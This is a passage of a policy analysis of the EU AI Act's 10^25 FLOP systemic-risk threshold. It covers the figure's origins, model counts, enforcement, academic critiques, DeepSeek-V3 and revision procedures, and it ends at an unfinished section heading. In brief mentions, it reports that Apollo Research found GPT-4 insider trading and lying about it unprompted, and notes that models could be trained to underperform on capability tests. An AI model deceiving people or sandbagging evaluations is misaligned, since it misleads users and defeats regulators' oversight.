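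The most convincing explanation is that 10^26 didn't fit the law's own definition. The presumption is supposed to identify models that match the most advanced ones. In late 2023, GPT-4 was the standard for comparison. It was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model. That was fine for the American order, whose officials wanted to catch only the next generation, but not for a European law defined by the current frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 solved the problem, and this explanation agrees with what the Commission told the press on 11 December.

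Negotiators may also have lowered the compute threshold because they had given up the business-user threshold, though the timing is the only evidence for this. Under the draft's business-user presumption, a popular model such as GPT-4 could have entered the systemic-risk tier because of its number of business users, whatever its compute. The final deal kept business users only as one factor that the Commission weighs when it designates a model individually. With a compute threshold of 10^26 and no user threshold, the tier would have been empty until the Commission evaluated or designated a model.

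The change could also have been part of the political bargain. The lower threshold and the switch to delegated acts both moved the text towards the position of the Parliament, which had wanted duties for all foundation models. The change is harder to explain as a concession to France, Germany and Italy, because a threshold of 10^26 would have protected Mistral and Aleph Alpha better. Those governments did gain lighter duties for models below the threshold, where both companies' models appeared to be in December 2023.

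None of this explains why the threshold was 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. As with the American threshold, the simplest answer is that people like round numbers, and 10^25 is the nearest power of ten below GPT-4's estimated compute. The margin was fairly thin. On Epoch's estimate, there was about a one in ten chance that GPT-4, the one model everybody expected the threshold to capture, was below it.

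## How many models and companies did the European threshold capture?

When the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, twelve developers had released about 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimates. At the time of the political deal in December 2023, three developers had released four such models. The duties applied to none of the 33 on the first day, because a provider has duties only for models it places on the EU market, and the deadline for models already there before August 2025 is August 2027.

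### The count at three dates

Epoch AI's June 2025 list also has 33 entries. Four date from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 12 from the first half of 2025. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure: o1, Sora and Veo 2 from 2024, and GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3 from 2025.

The table sorts the models by developer. Its last column leaves out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had previewed but not released, and adds Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, after Epoch had compiled the list.

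| Developer | Political deal, 8 Dec 2023 | Entry into force, 1 Aug 2024 | Start of duties, 2 Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Inflection AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Zhipu AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saudi Aramco | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Huawei | 0 | 0 | 1 |
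| **Models** | **4** | **15** | **33** |
| **Developers** | **3** | **9** | **12** |

Two of the dates are debatable. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra two days before the deal but didn't open it to users until February 2024. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 and released it that December, and the table uses the December date. Counting Sora from its preview would raise the total at entry into force to 16 models.

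Six new developers passed 10^25 FLOP in the eight months after the deal, but only three more did in the following year, while the number of models more than doubled. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models.

The total could be too low or too high. If all 22 of the models that Epoch couldn't confidently rule out were above 10^25 FLOP, which is very unlikely, its list would have 55 entries. If Epoch's compute estimates were slightly too high, both of Inflection's models and Mistral Large would drop off the list.

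Epoch could also have missed some models. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other developers in its database, and searched leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models, and found none at this scale. A large model that its developer never announced wouldn't appear in any of these places.

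Epoch AI projects from its data that around 30 notable models will exceed the higher figure of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. All of them would also exceed the European threshold, so this group alone would be nearly as large as the whole list of June 2025. In April 2026, the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that "tens of models" were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the total above 100 by the end of 2028.

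### Jack Clark's prediction

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had anticipated when drafting the law. Clark had an interest in the subject because the rules would cover Anthropic.

His argument was about money. He calculated what it would cost to rent enough chips to reach each threshold, assuming that a developer used Nvidia's H100, trained with 8-bit numbers, got 40 percent of the chip's peak speed and paid $2 per chip-hour. For 10^25 FLOP, the steps are:

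1. One chip performs 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.
2. Reaching 10^25 takes 10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 each, these cost about $6.9 million.
4. Adding half again for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups" gives $10.4 million.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million, ten times as much as one of 10^25. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral had spent more than $10 million training Mistral Large.

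The European Commission's estimate is higher, at tens of millions of euros. The Commission didn't show a calculation, but changing Clark's assumptions one at a time easily raises the cost to that range.

| Chip and number format | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | With Clark's extra half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 40% | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
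| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $14 million | $21 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 60% | $0.80 | $12 million | $18 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 34% | $0.80 | $21 million | Partly included |

The cost estimate for the H100 depends most on the number format. Clark pointed out that Inflection had trained with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, but a developer using the more usual 16-bit format would pay twice as much. For the older A100, he assumed 60 percent of peak speed, which he labelled "anecdata". According to the leak about GPT-4, its training reached only 32 to 36 percent, partly because of failures and restarts.

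Clark's estimate also covers only the final training run. Applying Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2 for the whole project raises the 16-bit H100 figure from $14 million to about $31 million, excluding staff. It isn't clear whether the Commission meant to include experiments. If it did, there is little disagreement, because Clark's figure is what an efficient developer would pay for one run, while the Commission's is closer to the full cost of developing a model.

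He was right about the number of AI systems. The experts Bloomberg quoted in December 2023 expected the threshold to cover only GPT-4, but 15 models were above it by the time the Act entered into force. His guess about Mistral also fits the reported cost of Mistral Large, though Epoch's compute estimate for the model can't confirm it because the estimate is based on the same report.

The number of companies is harder to judge, because no negotiator published an expected number that would give a firm basis for comparison. In December 2024, the European Commission still wrote that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Epoch's list has eleven developers by then, which is more than a handful, but the Commission had reason to ignore some of them because it regulates only the EU market.

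### On the EU market

A provider's duties depend on whether it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity. According to the European Commission, this can include supplying the model for free or releasing it as open source. It can also include purely internal use if the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

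Epoch compiled its list without regard to whether the models were offered in Europe. The list includes Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two models from Zhipu AI, but doesn't show whether any of these five was offered there. If none of the five was, the total for August 2025 falls from 33 models by twelve developers to 28 models by eight.

The remaining eight are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named the first five as examples of companies whose models the new rules would affect. Five to eight companies can reasonably be called "a handful", so the Commission's description and Epoch's list can both be right.

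The internal-use rule, by contrast, could make Epoch's count too low. If a developer ran a large unreleased model behind a product sold in Europe, the Act would treat that model as being on the market, but Epoch would have no way of knowing it existed.

### When several releases are one model

Epoch and the European Commission both avoid counting variants of a model separately, but they use different rules. Epoch leaves out new releases built on a model it already lists, such as the many adapted versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission counts all versions that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, however much the provider changes them afterwards and whatever names they are sold under.

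The Commission's rule could make the legal count lower than Epoch's. For example, if OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, those three entries on Epoch's list legally count as one model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo could also count as one, in which case the experts who counted only one model in December 2023 were closer to the legal count than they appear in the table.

Outsiders can't settle these cases. The Commission acknowledges that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that aren't public. It chose the rule because it couldn't find a good boundary between a small update and a new model, and wanted to give providers certainty.

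A separate rule limits the number of companies. When one company modifies another's model, it becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A company would therefore need more compute to significantly modify this model than to reach the threshold by training a new one. If the modifier can't find out or estimate a systemic-risk model's training compute, it uses a third of the threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to half the estimated training compute of Google's PaLM 2. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on adapting models. Until then, a popular open model adds one provider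 to the count, even if hundreds of companies adapt it.

### Models already on the market

The number of models with duties could jump on 2 August 2027, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by then.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this deadline. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version that includes the postponed deadlines, still gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older general-purpose models.

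All the models in the table, including every large model of 2023 and 2024, were released before the cut-off, so those on the EU market got two more years to comply. GPT-4 will be more than four years old when its deadline arrives. If a developer withdraws a model that old before the deadline, it will never have had to assess the model's systemic risks under the Act. Withdrawal is less practical for Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them even if Meta stops distributing the model.

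The transitional period can also cover new products. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If GPT-5 had a new large pretraining run, the duties applied immediately. If OpenAI built it from the pretraining run of an older model on the EU market, the European Commission's rule would treat the two as the same model, and the deadline would be in 2027. The Commission acknowledges that the transitional period may still apply to "a 'release' happening now".

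This generous arrangement gives companies an odd incentive to reuse an old pretraining run, because doing so postpones the duties even if later training makes the model much more capable. There is no evidence that any company has done this to gain time, and frontier developers have much bigger reasons for reusing a run or starting a new one. But the arrangement means that, in the two years after August 2025, a list of the best models on sale in Europe differs from a list of models with duties.

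In the first year, the European Commission promised leniency to companies following its code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to meet the duties. If they had not carried out every commitment at once, the Commission would assume good faith and help them comply. The promise lasted until 2 August 2026, when the Commission could start issuing fines.

### Notification in practice

The number of models that providers have reported to the European Commission would be the best measure of how many the threshold captured. Notification was one of the few duties for which the Commission allowed no leniency in the first year. It called the notice "straightforward" and expected providers to send it without further delay.

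The European Commission's explanations of the rules don't give the number of notified models or providers. The most informative, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes the year to August 2026. The Commission wrote that its AI Office had received information and held technical discussions with providers about their handling of systemic risks, and that "most of the relevant providers" had signed the code of practice. The office evidently knows which providers are relevant, so the Commission has left out the number more by choice than for lack of records.

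Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A list of names alone would reveal little about models already on sale, but competitors could learn what a company was planning if the list included a model still in training, which may be a reason for caution.

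The list of companies that signed the code is a poor guide to which ones the threshold captured, because any provider may sign, and one that doesn't must still meet its legal duties in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Amazon and Microsoft have no model on Epoch's list, while Meta, which didn't sign, has one, plus the unreleased Behemoth. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is written for providers of systemic-risk models.

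In March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The official's examples included the summary of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. This suggests that the office could not assume full disclosure, though it isn't evidence that large companies failed to notify it of their models.

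The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

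Those 30 companies received the requests because of duties that apply to all general-purpose models, not just those above the European threshold. The Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk figure. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers the same broad group. The lab found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one, leaving out models with a 2027 deadline. That suggests roughly 60 recent general-purpose models of all sizes had duties in August 2026. Fewer must have been above 10^25 FLOP, but the lab's count doesn't show how many.

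Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. So the office had already sorted the companies into two groups when it sent the requests. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq has 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler had first-hand knowledge of the process and 29 August was a Saturday.

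*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. These two companies are the most clearly subject to the rules in practice, and together account for 13 of the 33 models in the count.

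Any official count depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked that the EU be able to check these, including claims about compute. A check would hardly matter for a model like Grok-3, which is far above 10^25 FLOP, but it could decide whether a model near the threshold is counted, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A provider whose model had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could calculate 9 × 10^24 in good faith and never notify anyone.

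## Were the thresholds drawn around existing models rather than around danger?

Officials set both thresholds relative to the leading models of 2023, and nobody has shown that danger begins at either figure. Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept this but question whether it matters, since a threshold can help regulators choose which models to examine even if it doesn't mark where danger begins.

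Critics note that the European threshold is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the American one is about five times it. No published evidence shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, at 10^26, or anywhere in between. Critics therefore argue that the figures reflect how large AI models were when officials chose them, and would probably have been different if OpenAI had trained a larger or smaller model. In their view, a law meant to reduce danger should depend on something more closely connected with danger.

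It is hard to dispute that the thresholds were drawn with existing models in mind. An American official reportedly said the aim was to leave out existing models and catch the next generation, and the European law defines its category by comparison with the most advanced models. In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, wrote that the two jurisdictions had adopted different thresholds without elaborating on their reasons.

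The US government alone used several thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in effect since January 2025. It prohibits some deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and requires notification of others above 10^23. For models trained mainly on biological data, the prohibition starts at 10^24, ten times the reporting threshold for such models in Biden's order. The variety suggests that officials weren't working from a known point at which danger starts, though the rules had different purposes and their numbers needn't match.

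### Hooker's critique

The most detailed version of the charge is Sara Hooker's July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker was head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere had an interest in the rules and presented her evidence to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*, so her essay also served the company.

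Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Regulators have to examine too many models if a threshold is too low, and it becomes "decorative" if it is too high. She argues that a government would need to know which risks appear at which scale to tell whether a threshold is too low or too high, and none had published such an account.

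She accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no deployed model was above the American threshold and only a handful were above the European one. She concludes that the policies rested on a belief about future models, while models already in use posed considerable risks.

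Her larger objection is that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Developers can get more from the same compute by removing duplicate or poor training data, by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or by changing the model's design. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

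Much of this evidence compares models by their number of parameters, which is a poor guide to training compute. Llama 3 8B is small, but Meta trained it on so much text that it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the estimate for xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters. The leaderboard shows that small models improved a lot, but it doesn't show how much of that came from longer training, which would count toward a compute threshold.

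Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, are most reliable for a model's error in predicting text. They are much less reliable for particular abilities, and regulators need to know when a model will gain dangerous ones. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit these formulas to fewer than 100 models.

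xTrimoPGLM had already crossed the order's biological threshold, so it allows a rough test. In Hooker's judgement, the model did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. This is not the result of a safety test, but it is some evidence that the threshold did not mark a sudden change in risk.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically instead of a fixed number, for example one that selects the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. She would rank the models by an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that governments worry about. She compares this threshold to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises as wages grow.

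This proposal would tie the law more closely to measured risk, but also even more openly to existing models, because a model's ranking depends on what other developers have released. The leading critic therefore objects to the governments fixing one number, basing it on compute alone and not explaining it, rather than to using a relative standard.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker within weeks. They thought she had raised relevant problems but had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold and described the laws inaccurately. For instance, she called the thresholds hard-coded, which is only partly right because both the order and the Act directed officials to update them.

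They argue that a compute threshold only has to separate models that deserve a closer look from the much larger number that almost certainly don't. Testing then shows whether a model is dangerous and should determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full assessment. They also compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform doesn't suddenly become harmful at that size.

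Regulators could use capability tests as the first filter instead, but tests are expensive and experts disagree about how to run them. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to determine which models developers must test, and to base the remaining decisions on the test results.

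This answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, but it doesn't explain why the filter should be at 10^25 or 10^26. The argument for those numbers is that models larger than any yet tested are the most likely to have abilities nobody knows about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Christoph Winter, develops this argument at length. Heim co-wrote both defences, so they are not independent.

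Their main example is arithmetic. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got almost no sums right, but performance jumped in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because tests give no credit for nearly right answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that what matters in practice is often an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a driverless car crashes.

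Both sides therefore argue from the same premise, that developers can't predict what the largest models will be able to do. Hooker infers that nobody can know where to put the threshold, while her opponents infer that regulators should look hardest at those models.

The thresholds miss small, specialised models. When users of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical warfare agents, in under six hours. Governor Newsom made a similar point about small models when he vetoed California's first frontier AI bill. Heim and Koessler would leave most such tools to separate rules.

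### Untested models and models already in use

The argument about unknown abilities supports the American threshold better than the European one. The American threshold left out GPT-4, which people had been using for seven months when Biden signed the order, and applied only to larger models that nobody had yet examined. Transformer accepts that GPT-4 can't design biological weapons, but argues that a later model might be able to.

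The argument weakens as models grow. By the summer of 2025, xAI had released two models trained with about five times the compute of the American threshold. California's law still uses 10^26, so it now covers models already in public use. To follow the original reasoning, legislators would have to raise the figure each time developers tested and released a larger model.

The European threshold covers every model that the American one would have covered, plus those trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that included GPT-4 and its competitors. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should believe that no current model has worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements, while one who chooses 10^25 should have concluded that models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra already need regulation.

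The EU could defend that conclusion without claiming that GPT-4 was dangerous. Millions of people using a model for months will find many of its faults, but they aren't systematically testing whether it can help with a cyberattack. The European Commission, as quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, says that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". Heim and Koessler add that governments may want to check companies' claims that their models are safe, and ensure that every frontier company does the tests.

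A safety margin could also justify the lower figure. Developers keep finding ways to improve a model after its main training run, so Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a margin of about a factor of ten. If officials expected serious danger to begin above 10^26 FLOP, that margin would put the threshold at 10^25. The argument is sensible, but no European official is on record as having made it.

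These reasons fit the testing duties best. Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, because a mistake has worse consequences. The two laws seem to go against that principle, since the Act has the stricter duties and the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act mostly consistent with their approach, because a provider can contest its model's classification and the code of practice can vary the safeguards according to test results.

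### What tests of GPT-4-class models found

The tests of 2023 and 2024 give the European position a little support. Heim and Koessler wrote that models at the frontier "may already be considered to show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities", citing work by OpenAI, Anthropic, and Phuong and colleagues. They also noted that some of the companies had reported that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The two statements are compatible because a model can make progress on part of a dangerous task without being able to complete it.

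According to Pistillo and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research showed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that GPT-4 could take illegal actions such as insider trading and then lie about them, without being told to do either. OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than seven months earlier, so the result is good evidence that wide use doesn't reveal everything about a model. It is weaker evidence for a threshold of 10^25, because it doesn't show that smaller models would have behaved differently.

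Reassuring results from this period also deserve caution, because the first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities had appeared only about a year before Heim and Koessler wrote, and researchers had not agreed on standard methods. In late 2023, European negotiators could reasonably have thought that GPT-4 needed more testing, but they had no good evidence that it had reached a new level of danger.

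### DeepSeek-V3

The most important counterexample to the European threshold came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

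This total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is about a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. It is consistent with the hardware figures. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is realistic. To reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time, each chip would have had to run three times as fast, at about its peak speed.

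Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold. Hooker recommends that regulators count the compute for all of a model's experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them. But the smaller figure already covers the training of every expert, since each one processes only some of the tokens.

DeepSeek compared the model's performance with that of several competitors that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP:

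| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3's | DeepSeek-V3's results in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 | Better overall |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 | Similar overall; worse on facts in English |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 11 | Similar overall; worse on facts in English and software engineering |

These are the company's own results, though *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, repeats the overall comparison. The compute estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are based on their benchmark scores. The same method gave an estimate 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek's previous model, so the advantage in compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be much smaller than it looks.

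The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is stronger, because Meta published the numbers needed to calculate its compute. On Epoch's trend for the hardest questions in the GPQA science test, twelve times the compute should raise a model's score by about 13 percentage points. DeepSeek reported that its model scored 59.1 percent on GPQA, higher than any other open model, including Llama. At this level, differences in training method evidently mattered more than a twelvefold difference in compute.

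Heim and Koessler had anticipated this kind of problem. They argued that a developer can't simply use less compute to avoid regulation, because with the same methods the model would be worse. Better methods do reduce the compute needed, but they expected that to happen gradually. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that improved algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, by which time that rate would have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-4 to:

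2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2^(21/9) ≈ 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 used a little less than this and, judging by DeepSeek's comparisons, was better than the original GPT-4, so it was only somewhat ahead of the trend. At the same rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with 10^25 FLOP by about January 2024, seven months before the Act entered into force. If the EU aimed to cover every model as capable as GPT-4, its threshold was probably already too high when it became law.

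The European presumption is about capabilities, but it applied to Llama 3.1 405B and not to DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most of the benchmarks in the comparison. These results don't show that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous, because the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and programming, which are only loosely related to the harms that regulators fear.

### Computation at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers a question. A system can improve its results by writing out its reasoning before it answers, generating many answers and selecting the best, or searching for documents and reading them first.

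The amounts are tiny compared with training. In use, each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, so if DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need:

2 × 37 billion × 10,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP

That is less than a billionth of its training compute. The total across millions of users can exceed the training compute, but the law doesn't count that total, and it wouldn't measure the model's ability in any single task.

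Hooker cites an estimate that techniques of this kind, together with other improvements after training, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would be equivalent to a model trained with about 10^26, the American threshold. At the high end, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could match one at the European threshold of 10^25 that lacked these improvements. Developers can also choose to use less compute for training and more for each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore lists computation at the time of use among the main ways capable models can stay under a training threshold.

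Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the largest models should usually stay ahead, because developers can improve them in the same ways as smaller ones and some techniques work better on large models. They thought improvements after training were unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, training compute can still identify the leading models, but a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

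In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but was trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek did this through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *LLMs4All* puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. The extra training counts towards the European compute total, but the computation R1 uses to reason when answering does not.

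### Designating a model below the threshold

The law can still include such models. Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, any model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk category, whatever its training compute. The Commission can designate a model individually, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisory panel. Biden's order had no comparable procedure for individual models.

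Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Heim and Koessler list several others, including the model's capabilities, its number of users, and its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 for its capabilities or wide use.

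Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that, when asked about DeepSeek in spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the company had reached "frontier capabilities" with less compute. He said that the AI Office could designate models based on capabilities, but did not say that the Commission would designate DeepSeek. The law firm thought it highly likely that a mainstream app like DeepSeek would be considered for designation, whether or not it met the threshold.

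Designation is a good answer to the criticism that the law doesn't cover capable models below 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't provide the early warning that makes a compute threshold useful. The Commission must first notice a finished model and gather evidence about it. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded the weights of an open model like DeepSeek-V3.

It also doesn't help providers of harmless models above the threshold, who still have to prove that their models are harmless. Regnier acknowledged that "large numbers of models" had probably exceeded the threshold.

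## Should the European threshold be raised?

Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on what it wants the threshold to do. The current figure of 10^25 FLOP is already too low to give the Commission a short list of the largest new models, but too high to cover every model as capable as GPT-4, because developers can now reach that capability with less compute. Companies, several experts and the French and German governments have called for a revision, most of them for a higher figure. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but had apparently not done so by October 2026.

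### How the Commission can change the figure

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it also decides when a change is necessary. Under the same paragraph, it must supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities.

The law gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could call for a change in the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and more developers cross a fixed threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

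The procedure is in Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have chosen.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, or six if one of them asks for an extension.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

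The Parliament and the Council can block the act but can't rewrite it. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, which the Commission holds for renewable five-year periods.

The version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and there is no public sign of a delegated act since then.

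### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider can also seek an exception for a single model when it notifies the Commission. The Commission must reject any argument the provider can't substantiate. The argument must concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk is difficult if the provider has to notify the Commission before training, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the provider could compare the planned model's design or functions with those of existing models. For example, a company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could point to similar models that are now well behind the best ones. If the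 Commission accepted such arguments, it would exempt, case by case, some of the models that a higher threshold would exempt automatically.

Under the Act, providers whose models the Commission has designated individually can request a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons. Article 52 doesn't offer the same procedure to a provider whose model is in the category because of its compute.

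No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. Some may have tried without saying so, because their best argument is that their model is worse than their competitors', and few companies would want to publicize that.

### Who wants a change?

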